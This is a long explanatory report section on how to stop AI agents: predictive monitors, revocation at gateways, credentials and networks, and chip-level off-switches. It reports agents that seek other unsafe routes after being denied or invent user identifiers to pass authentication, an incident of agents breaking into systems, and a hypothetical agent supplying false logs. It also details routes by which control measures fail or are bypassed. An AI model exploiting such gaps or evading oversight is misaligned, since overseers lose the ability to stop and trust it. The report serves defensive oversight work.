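Knight's emails reported a fault that had already happened. A monitor that could predict an agent's harmful action from its earlier steps would give people more time. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied agents that leak data through a series of ordinary steps, such as reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it outside the company.

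After every step, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. They used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to the others. They treat the levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning the agent never leaves it, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

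Multiplying these probabilities over several steps gives the chance of a violation within, say, the next five. When that chance exceeds a threshold, the monitor blocks the action, warns the agent or asks a person. Each check takes less than a millionth of a second because the probabilities are calculated in advance.

The risk of a violation depended heavily on the kind of task, so the monitor uses separate probabilities for each of four kinds. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, that chance was below 5% at every level.

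Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 runs they had set aside. It caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 harmless runs (11.8%). Its warnings came 3.7 steps ahead on average. A language model that judged each step on its own caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of harmless runs.

A much simpler rule would have separated runs with violations from runs without them about as well as the monitor did. Of the 357 runs, all 100 research-and-communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157. Flagging every run in those two categories, without watching the agent, would have caught 97% of violations with 12% false alarms. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can distinguish a dangerous run from a harmless one of the same kind.

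More than half of the test runs contained a violation, so 36 of the monitor's 40 alarms were right. If one run in 10,000 contained a violation and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be right.

If each step takes between 100 milliseconds and three seconds, a warning of 3.7 steps comes 0.4 to 11 seconds ahead. That is enough time for a gateway to hold an action, but a person who needs a minute to decide can intervene only if the agent waits.

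The study has other limitations. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran the agents in a simulated environment, almost always with a single model, Claude Sonnet. Their labels depend on which tools an agent used, so an email could count as a violation even if the agent had properly removed the private data. The violations arose during ordinary work, and the study did not test an agent that was trying to get past the monitor.

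*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a harder test, because each step the monitor sees looks acceptable by itself. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria and then revises their weights so that it can favour candidates chosen in advance. The monitor must predict the outcome before the first openly unethical step. Scores combine the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and flagging every run would earn 0.667. Human raters scored 0.907, after the researchers excluded those who did very badly. Gemma3-27B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.839, while three models trained as safety filters scored between 0.175 and 0.261. These are older models, but the result suggests that training a filter on openly harmful behaviour does little to help it recognise preparation.

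Waiting makes prediction easier but leaves less time to act. *JANUS* (2026) tested a monitor called VANGUARD on three sets of tasks while limiting how much of each run it could see. On average, attacks succeeded 28% of the time when it saw only the first quarter of a run, 17.5% when it saw half, and 7.2% when it saw everything. Conversations may leave more time to act, because the system waits for a person between turns. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) reports a method that anticipated 88.3% of violations in conversations.

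Even a good forecast may not make an agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave four agents forecasts of what their next actions would lead to. When the forecasts were only advice, two of the four followed safety rules less well on digital office tasks than without forecasts. When a forecast could block an action and send it back for revision, all four improved on those tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, however, blocking increased the share of tasks that one agent completed safely and reduced it for the other three. Blocking also made the models process about six times as much text on the office tasks and three times as much on the household tasks.

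Some of the improvement remained when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the model reconsider, whatever the forecast contains. The forecasts were also least reliable when they looked further ahead, where they would have given people the most time. For payments that can't be reversed, it seems safer to use forecasts to choose which requests the gateway holds than to let a payment through because no forecast predicted a problem.

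## Stopping an agent through its tools, credentials and network

The third condition is that the stop covers every route by which the agent can act, because even a timely stop fails if another route stays open. A company can cut off a software agent at five main points, but a cutoff at any one of them leaves something running.

| Cut point | Who sends the command | What enforces it | How fast it acts | What it leaves running |
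|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action gateway | An operator or monitoring program | The gateway | At the next request, once every gateway has the new rule | The agent, and any tool it can reach without the gateway |
| Credential | An administrator, through the service that issued it | Each service that accepts the credential | Seconds to a day | The agent, its other credentials, and work that services have already accepted |
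| Network connection | A network administrator or monitoring program | A firewall or the operating system | Almost at once | Changes on the agent's own machine, and work already sent elsewhere |
| Running process | An operator | The operating system | Up to 30 seconds under a common default | Queued work, scheduled jobs and helper agents |
| Model service or cloud account | The customer or the provider | The provider | Depends on the provider's procedure | Programs that need no model, and other companies' services |

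### Denial at the gateway

Denying requests at the action gateway is usually the fastest cutoff and the easiest to limit to one tool. But a large company may run many gateways, and each may keep its own copy of the agent's permissions to avoid querying a central server for every request. The cutoff then works only once every copy has changed.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the revocation of an agent's permission into six stages: the issuer records the revocation, the issuer queues a message, the issuer gets an acknowledgement, a receiver stores the message, every gateway starts refusing the agent's requests, and no further effects occur. The first four stages can't establish that the stop worked, because two systems can have identical records through the fourth stage while a gateway in one of them still holds the old permission.

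To demonstrate this, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on a network of 16 cloud servers and blocked the link between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways still let through all 112 of the calls they handled, out of 225 in the test, and all 112 changed a file or a database. The test's design fixed that share, so it doesn't show how often such faults happen. In a smaller test with a live agent, working gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. With the fault in place, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which produced 145 effects.

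A gateway can instead fail closed, meaning it blocks actions when a check fails or gives no answer. TechTarget recommends locking or restricting an agent whenever the control system loses its connection. The four outdated gateways would then have refused the 112 calls, provided they noticed the broken link. But an ordinary network fault would also stop legitimate payments.

### Credentials that outlive their revocation

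The speed of a revocation depends on how the receiving service checks the credential. Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard under which a program presents an access token instead of a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two kinds of token. One is a reference that the service checks with the issuer at every use, so the issuer can cancel it at once. The other is self-contained. The service reads the permissions from the token, so a revocation reaches the service only if the issuer has a separate way to notify it.

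The alternative is to make access tokens expire quickly and let the program fetch new ones with a longer-lived refresh token. This works as a dead-man's switch, a cutoff that acts unless someone renews permission to continue. An operator who can't wait for the expiry has to revoke both tokens, because the refresh token may otherwise obtain a new access token, and an access token already issued may work until it expires.

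Access tokens last an hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. The faulty agent that paid €18,000 every two seconds could make 1,800 more payments in that time. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found they made its services less reliable, so it now has the issuer notify some services of events such as a disabled account. A notification usually takes effect almost immediately but can take 15 minutes, or 450 payments. Tokens under this system last up to 28 hours, so if a service misses a notification, an agent could keep its access for much longer than with a one-hour token.

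Software gets less of this protection than people do. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and excludes the "managed identities" that many programs on Microsoft's cloud use. Where it applies, an administrator can mark an application as compromised and end its access without waiting 60 to 90 minutes for a token to expire, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains. But in a test described in michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, a practitioner deleted an application's identity and its token kept working for up to 24 hours after issue, contrary to Microsoft's documentation. A company can check its own setup by revoking a test credential and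 then trying to use it.

On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, programs take on a "role", a set of permissions, for a limited session. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, revocation blocks all actions by sessions that began before the command or within about 30 seconds after it. Sessions that begin later are unaffected, so the operator also has to remove the agent's ability to take on the role, or it can start a new session.

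Google Cloud typically applies a changed access policy in two minutes but may take seven or more, according to Google's *Access change propagation*. Removing an agent from a group that has access can take hours to take effect, and removals generally spread more slowly than additions. In an emergency, the operator should therefore change the policy rather than the group's membership.

### Closing the network, ending the process, suspending the service

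Closing an agent's network connections works whatever credentials it holds. The block has to sit outside the agent's process, in a firewall or the operating system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

Ending the process can take time. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, first signals a program to shut down, then kills it if it is still running after 30 seconds by default, according to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*. The delay lets ordinary software save its work, but it would also let the faulty agent make 15 more payments. Raveendran (2024) notes that operators can change this period, so a company could set a much shorter one for agents that move money.

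Many operators will instead press the pause or cancel button in the agent's own software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six popular frameworks for building agents and found that, in all six, an action already under way could take effect after the software had reported the cancellation. Five of the frameworks can also pause an agent until a person approves an action, and all five had a worse fault. If the agent requested two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the framework paused that one and carried out the other. A person who then rejected the whole step would be too late to prevent the other action.

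Live models triggered this fault in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models avoided the fault by making changes one at a time. It therefore seems uncommon in ordinary work, but Khan could produce it reliably by hiding instructions in material the agent read.

How quickly a customer can have the model service suspended depends on the provider. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI adopted a procedure in which staff pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. Pausing by default is sensible, but the faulty agent would make 900 payments in half an hour. Suspending the model service also would not stop a scheduled program that pays invoices, because the program does not need a model. Suspending the company's whole cloud account would stop the program if it runs there, but it would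 also stop everything else in the account.

### A full stop, in order

Suppose the payment agent has queued 40 payments of €18,000, which a separate program will send to the bank. It has also scheduled a midnight job to pay recurring invoices and delegated refunds to a helper agent. All of these use the same bank credential as the payroll software.

An operator notices something wrong and ends the agent's process. The dashboard now shows the agent as stopped, but €720,000 in queued payments still goes out, a helper the agent created keeps issuing refunds, and a job it scheduled for midnight still runs. Ending the process may also have destroyed the only list of the agent's jobs and helpers.

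Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a similar case, in which a controller receives a successful cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. A message that the agent queued earlier can still cause the effect. Their remedy is to prevent the agent from gaining new authority first, then make every receiving service refuse the old authority, and then account for whatever remains. For the payment agent, the order would be roughly this:

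1. Set every gateway to deny the agent's requests, and stop issuing credentials to the agent and its helpers.
2. Have the bank revoke the credential, and check that it rejects a harmless test request. This blocks the queue, the helper and the midnight job together. In the same call, ask the bank to cancel any instruction it has accepted but not settled.
3. Block the network connections of the machines that run the agent and its helper.
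4. Empty the queue, delete the scheduled job and stop the helper.
5. Save the agent's records, end its process and suspend its access to the model.

An operator should still end the process if that is the quickest step available, as Summer Yue did when her agent was deleting emails. The operator should not then assume that the agent has stopped.

Zhu and Wang tested their method on scripted scenarios. In three runs, the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew authority at its source, and an action the agent had already scheduled went through. In four others, the receiving service also refused the old authority, and the action failed. These tests are small and artificial. The method also reports a stop as "indeterminate" if any evidence is missing and never counts a timeout as success, a practice worth copying.

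Even revoking a permission at the receiving service can fail to stop work that the service has already accepted. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested Kafka, software that many companies use to pass records between programs. The test paused a request just after Kafka had authorised it, removed the permission, and waited until every server had applied the change. The paused request still wrote its record. NATS, a similar system, could report no stored or pending messages while work it had already handed out could still send new ones.

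To fix the Kafka problem, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new uses of a revoked permission and reports completion only after earlier requests have finished. The operator then knows when the effects have ended. But the gate still lets those earlier requests finish, so a bank using one would accurately report the stop without preventing the last few payments.

### Shared identities and helper agents

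In the example, revoking the bank credential also stops payroll. AWS similarly warns that revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone who uses that role. An operator who knows this may hesitate to revoke access, so the company should give each agent its own identity before anything goes wrong.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a registration record for each agent. The record lists the agent's unique identifier, its owner, the tools it may use, whether it may create sub-agents, and which actions need human approval. An operator can use the record to look up what a stop has to cover.

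Hundreds of running copies of an agent can present the same credential, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, and the credential doesn't prove that an agent is doing what its owner wants. Revoking a shared credential stops every copy that depends on it, but the company can't use it to stop only the faulty copy, and its logs may not show which copy made a payment. Tying each credential to a particular protected area of a processor makes it harder to copy. Neither measure stops copies on unknown machines that don't need the company's credentials.

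Ending an agent's session may also leave its identity in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems after a company revokes its access. If the company doesn't intend to use the agent again, it has to delete those too.

Helper agents complicate revocation further. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that withdrawing an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, down the whole chain of delegation. That would stop the refund helper, but it could also stop a helper that another department had separately authorised. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent authorisation remains. Zhu and Wang add that the shared agent must switch explicitly to the other authorisation, because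 otherwise it could use that authorisation to finish the stopped agent's work.

### One unguarded route

All of this assumes that the company knows how the agent can act. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths from a model's output to an effect. These include calling a tool over the network, starting another program, opening its own connection, writing a file directly and leaving a job with the machine's scheduler. An ordinary gateway for network tools reliably checks only one of the 15.

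Adding more controls of the same type doesn't close the gap. Five paths bypass every control above the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and the network. These paths include direct file changes, scheduled jobs and programs that keep running in the background. A control inside the kernel could in principle observe 13 of the paths, and a 14th in some setups. But it would observe only low-level events, such as a program opening a file, and couldn't link them to a particular tool or task.

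Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis by running 15 actions, which covered four of the paths, under real controls. A gateway combined with the agent software's own permission system checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, the two would presumably have checked every action except one network message. "Checked" means only that a control had the chance to refuse the action, so a badly written rule could still allow it.

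The payment agent needs only one unguarded route to bypass the gateway. If the bank credential is stored in a file that the agent can read, the agent can write a short program that contacts the bank directly. The company can prevent this by blocking all outgoing connections except those to the gateway, which stopped both attempts at direct network access in the *guardscope* tests. It can also keep the credential with an intermediary, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* calls credential separation. The agent then can't authenticate to the bank even if it finds a connection. Doing both is better because each protects against mistakes in the other.

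Permissions also widen over time. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a company approves an agent to read a calendar, and the agent later gains access to email or payments. Nobody has changed the agent's code, so nothing prompts a new review. Before the agent can use a new tool, the company should approve that tool separately and check that calls to it pass through the gateway.

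### Agents whose scope changes

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argues that the University of California, Berkeley's risk-management standards for agents suit a static deployment better than an agent. The standards recommend defined levels of autonomy, minimal permissions and emergency shutdown, but the essay objects that agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified at deployment. It adds that a shutdown designed for one agent does not stop other agents that the first has started.

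The essay proposes checking each action against approved boundaries as the agent requests it, which answers part of the objection well. If every route to the bank passes through the gateway, a payment has to pass a check even if the agent has repeatedly changed its plan unnoticed or a helper requests the payment. The essay also objects that the agent has already made the important decisions by the time a checkpoint triggers. That matters less for a cutoff, since a decision to pay does no harm until a program executes it.

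Someone still has to set the approved boundaries. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The system then checks every tool call against that policy. *ActGov* (2026) similarly limits the agent to the minimum permissions for its task. A policy written for one task can be much narrower than one covering everything the agent might do. But it stays fixed during the task, so if the work legitimately changes direction, the system will either block it or need a way to widen the policy. If the agent can widen the policy itself, it could escape the check.

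### How well runtime enforcement works

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a system Meta uses in production cut the success rate of attacks by 90%, to 1.75%, on AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter hidden malicious instructions. That is a strong result for a single attempt, but an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

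Blocking legitimate work is a serious problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an earlier study in which monitors flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. At that rate, a company whose agent handled 100 ordinary jobs a day would face about 29 needless interruptions daily, and its staff would probably soon loosen the rules or switch them off.

Some gates do much better. Khan built one outside the agent frameworks and made every action pass through it. It blocked all the late and unapproved actions that he had measured, refused no legitimate changes in the customer-service tasks, and added about a millisecond to each change. Its task is easier than detecting an attack, because it only has to check whether someone has paused, rejected or cancelled an action. It also depends on no action bypassing it, a condition that *guardscope* found so hard to meet.

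*ToolGuardian* (2026) reports correct decisions in all 20 of its test scenarios, but its developers designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the result mainly shows that the software applies the rules as written. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks on tool requests could even raise the share of tasks completed, because they blocked changes that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

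A high blocking rate doesn't mean that the agent works safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, even where enforcement intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions. After a denial, agents looked for other unsafe ways to reach the same result, and some invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. *Sapien* returns each denial to the agent so that it can correct itself, which is reasonable after an honest mistake. But if an agent can make irreversible payments, the company's gateway should refuse all its requests after a few denials in a row, until a person has looked at them.

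## Stopping the computers: chips and data centres

Every copy of an AI model needs computers and electricity, so cutting these off could in principle stop systems that software controls miss. Gateways, credentials and firewalls stop an agent only where someone controls the software and is willing to intervene. They can't stop a copy running on a stranger's rented server or on stolen chips in an unknown building.

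### Shutting down servers

Data-centre staff can shut down the servers that run an AI system or disconnect them from the network. A disconnected system keeps running but cannot send anything out, and evidence in memory that a loss of power would erase is preserved. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutdown technically fairly straightforward if the system runs only in data centres.

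The staff have to know which servers to shut down and agree to do it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, where several companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and extracts payments while supplying the firm with false logs. The firm sees nothing wrong, and the model's developer has no control over the servers. That leaves the data centre's operator, who may be unwilling or unreachable. A court order could compel the operator to act but would take time.

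Cutting power to the whole building would also stop every other tenant's computers, which might hold hospital records or process card payments. The operator can usually limit the damage by switching off only the firm's racks. On a cloud service, one server may run several customers' programs, so switching off only the servers the firm uses could still stop other customers' work.

### Cutting the electricity supply

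If nobody inside a data centre will act, the authorities could try to cut off its electricity from outside. Colgan and colleagues put this last on a list of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. They call it "at best a weak backstop", partly because data centres have their own backup power.

An accident in Virginia demonstrated this on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service, and protection systems at data centres reacted to the disturbance. According to PJM, which operates the grid there, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected without warning and switched to on-site backup. When the first group disconnected, the grid's voltage rose, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM lost nearly 4% of its total demand and took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits.

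To stop the computers, an authority therefore has to stop the generators and batteries too, which probably means sending someone to the site. A person with access there could instead switch off the right servers. Cutting off many data centres at once would also disturb the power supply to everyone else on the grid.

Existing power-cut laws don't solve this. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) has utilities prepare to reduce the consumption of large new customers when the grid runs short, and install the equipment needed to do so. It also allows the grid operator to let large customers with backup generators choose between running them and using less power. Either choice serves the law's purpose of freeing electricity for other customers, but a data centre that chooses its generators can keep all its computers running.

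### A lock inside the chip

All these methods require someone to find the building. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a cutoff for chips whose location is unknown. An "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded and offline, so the proposed cutoff is a dead-man's switch, which works much like an expiring access token.

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a simple task that the chip can't do without, such as addition or routing data. It works as follows:

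1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to perform its task.
2. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, called a nonce. The chip sends the number out, probably through its owner, to an authoriser.
3. If the authoriser permits the use, it signs a licence for that number with a private key that it keeps to itself.
4. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. A licence for any other number fails the check, so the owner can't reuse an old one.
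5. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops performing its task, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The random number has 128 bits, so an accidental repeat is extremely unlikely. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, where each block receives two licences a day for five years. That is about 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches any of the earlier ones is about 10⁻²⁶.

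Having so many blocks makes the lock hard to break. An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness, but someone trying to unlock this chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and he does not promise that nobody could ever unlock a single chip.

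The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Design may be a bigger problem, since Petrie expects thousands of extra blocks to complicate the chip's layout. A faulty block could also halt legitimate work.

This is a design on paper, and Petrie reports no working chip.

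### How long a refused chip keeps running

The authoriser stops a chip by refusing its next licence, but the chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance. If *A* operations remain and the chip performs *r* operations a second, it runs for another *A*/*r* seconds. This delay adds to the time needed to detect the danger and decide to act.

If a licence covers one day of work at full speed, a chip that has just received one can run for another 24 hours after the authoriser decides to stop it. In that time, the faulty agent that pays €18,000 every two seconds could make 43,200 more payments. Because the allowance counts operations instead of hours, the same licence would last ten days on a chip running at a tenth of full speed. Counting elapsed time would prevent this extra delay, but each block would then need a clock that the chip's owner couldn't tamper with.

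Shorter licences make a refused chip stop sooner but leave it more vulnerable to network faults. To survive a two-day fault, a chip must always hold at least two days of allowance in reserve, and it can use that reserve to keep running for two days after the authoriser refuses it a licence. Every licence length involves this trade-off, because a refused licence and a lost one have the same effect on the chip. With a five-minute reserve, a refused chip would stop after at most 150 more payments, but any fault longer than five minutes would halt every chip that depended on the authoriser.

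Shorter licences also require the authoriser to issue more signatures. With Petrie's million chips and 1,000 blocks per chip, two licences a day require about 23,000 signatures a second, while a licence every five minutes would require 3.3 million a second.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup way to deliver them. Waiting days for a licence to expire is acceptable if the danger is a stolen shipment of chips or a training run that takes months, but it is too slow to stop an action due in seconds. Someone has to block that action at a gateway or shut down the server.

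Petrie's design does offer one faster stop. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so after even a brief loss of power the chip can't run without a new licence. An authority that could briefly interrupt both the grid supply and the backup could then keep the chips from running by refusing licences. The same feature would slow recovery from an ordinary power failure, since a data centre couldn't restart until its new licences arrived.

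### Firmware locks and offline licences

A simpler lock could use security features that many chips already have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an "offline licensing" scheme in which a licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Petrie's earlier version puts these functions in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. It relies on secure boot, a common feature that checks the firmware's signature before the device starts.

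The licence carries the identification number of one chip, so it won't work on another. It also carries a serial number, which lets the chip reject licences older than the last one it used. A signature prevents the owner from forging a licence.

Intel already sells processors with a similar lock. Customers must buy a licence through Intel On Demand before they can use certain functions. But someone trying to unlock AI chips would spend far more on the attempt than a customer trying to cheat Intel, because they might gain a military advantage rather than just a cheaper processor. Petrie considers firmware the fastest way to introduce a lock, but warns that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it.

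Some versions would slow the system rather than stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. That would make a large training run impractical, because a day's work would take 100 days. If the payment agent slowed in proportion, it could still make 432 payments a day. The RAND design would therefore limit AI development, but it wouldn't cut off a deployed agent.

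A third approach places a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor wipes its secrets or permanently disables the chip. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. All instructions and data pass through the processor, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip.

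### How close these measures are to use

Barnett and colleagues grade measures for halting AI by technological readiness. Data-centre controls receive the highest grade, which means they face no technical obstacle. Controls built into chips receive the lowest grade, given to measures that have no working prototype.

Ansari reached similar conclusions in April 2026. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account, although the customer may move to another provider or use its own machines. Embedded off-switches still need research and development. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become common. If a programme began now, the chips would therefore become common between 2032 and 2034.

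Adding hardware to existing chips might be faster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought developers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and then retrofit it. Seventeen months later, Ansari still considered the technology to be at the research stage. Scher and Thiergart also note that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, and a government that can send inspectors into a data centre can probably have the servers there switched off.

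The measures closest to being used track chips but don't stop them. U.S. lawmakers are considering adding the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, to the annual defence bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. The mechanism would have to help establish whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, and periodic on-site audits could qualify. Rehman objects that smugglers could move chips before a predictable audit, which seems right.

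The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By December NVIDIA was requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run a verification tool and planned to send inspectors, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

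Tracking chips could still make a cutoff possible later. Barnett and colleagues note that authorities have to know where chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down.

### NVIDIA's objection

Petrie's blocks would need the support of leading chip designers, but NVIDIA accepts only tracking and rejects remote shutdown. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the U.S. government a way to read users' messages and that researchers found to have serious flaws. It adds that hospitals use NVIDIA's chips in scanners and airports use them in radar systems.

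Parts of this objection don't apply to Petrie's design. The Clipper Chip gave outsiders access to private data, whereas a security block checks whether the chip has permission to run. The lock also wouldn't be secret, since the owner would have to keep requesting licences. A law could cover only the chips that large AI data centres use and leave out those in scanners and radar.

The point about a single weakness is harder to answer. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authoriser's private key, the chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal. Foreign governments might also refuse to buy chips that another country could disable. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones.

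### Stolen keys and ageing signatures

A thief who obtained the private key could issue unlimited licences, and the blocks would accept them all because the signatures would be genuine. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, which also affects who has the power to order a stop. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the chips. The authoriser couldn't fix those chips by choosing a new key, because the old public key is built into the circuit.

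The signature method can also become obsolete. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge. The same weakness would let a forger unlock every block that used the method, without having to attack each one separately.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement describes no immediate threat to the public and says the weaknesses do not affect the U.S. government's post-quantum standards. It does not name the affected algorithms, so readers cannot tell whether Petrie's signature method is one of them. The companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027. They can do that by changing software, but changing a signature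 check wired into a chip requires a new chip.

Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography. One block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. For each licence, the block picks 50 of them at random, and the authoriser has to supply their values. After about 100 licences, or roughly five years, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Those 25 bits have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations, and trying them all would take about a year if the block accepted one guess a second.

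To conserve its secret bits, this kind of block would receive a licence only once a month. That makes no difference while the other blocks work, because they would stop the chip sooner. But if an attacker learned to forge the daily licences, the chip could keep running for up to a month after being refused a licence.

### Chips already sold

An embedded lock cannot stop chips sold before it existed. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock, the older chips would provide only about 4% of the total computing power after four years.

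That would make it much harder to train a leading model without permission. It would do less to stop someone from running one because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The computers that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could train it. The older chips' share of the total would shrink, but enough of them could remain to run many copies of such a system.

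Every new chip would also need the lock, because buyers could avoid it if even one large manufacturer left it out. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed a similar operating licence in 2024, wants countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate so that all such chips include the mechanism.

### Open-weight models and untracked copies

Some developers publish their models' weights, and their cutoffs can't stop the copies other people download. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, which have no security blocks and need no authoriser. Barnett and colleagues give controls on consumer computers their lowest readiness grade, and such controls would affect very many people who have nothing to do with the danger.

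A more precise lock, which Petrie mentions as future work, might let a chip run only approved models. This would help with data-centre chips that had the lock, but a downloaded model could still run on any machine without one.

Copies that spread without permission present the same problem, and investigators also have to find them. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing network addresses or looking for text that a particular model produced. They warn that the search could be effectively impossible if copies run on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker has taken over. If there are 20 copies and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each, the chance that they find all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Any copy they miss may create more. Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting computers down is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new ones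 faster than anyone can detect it and order the shutdown.

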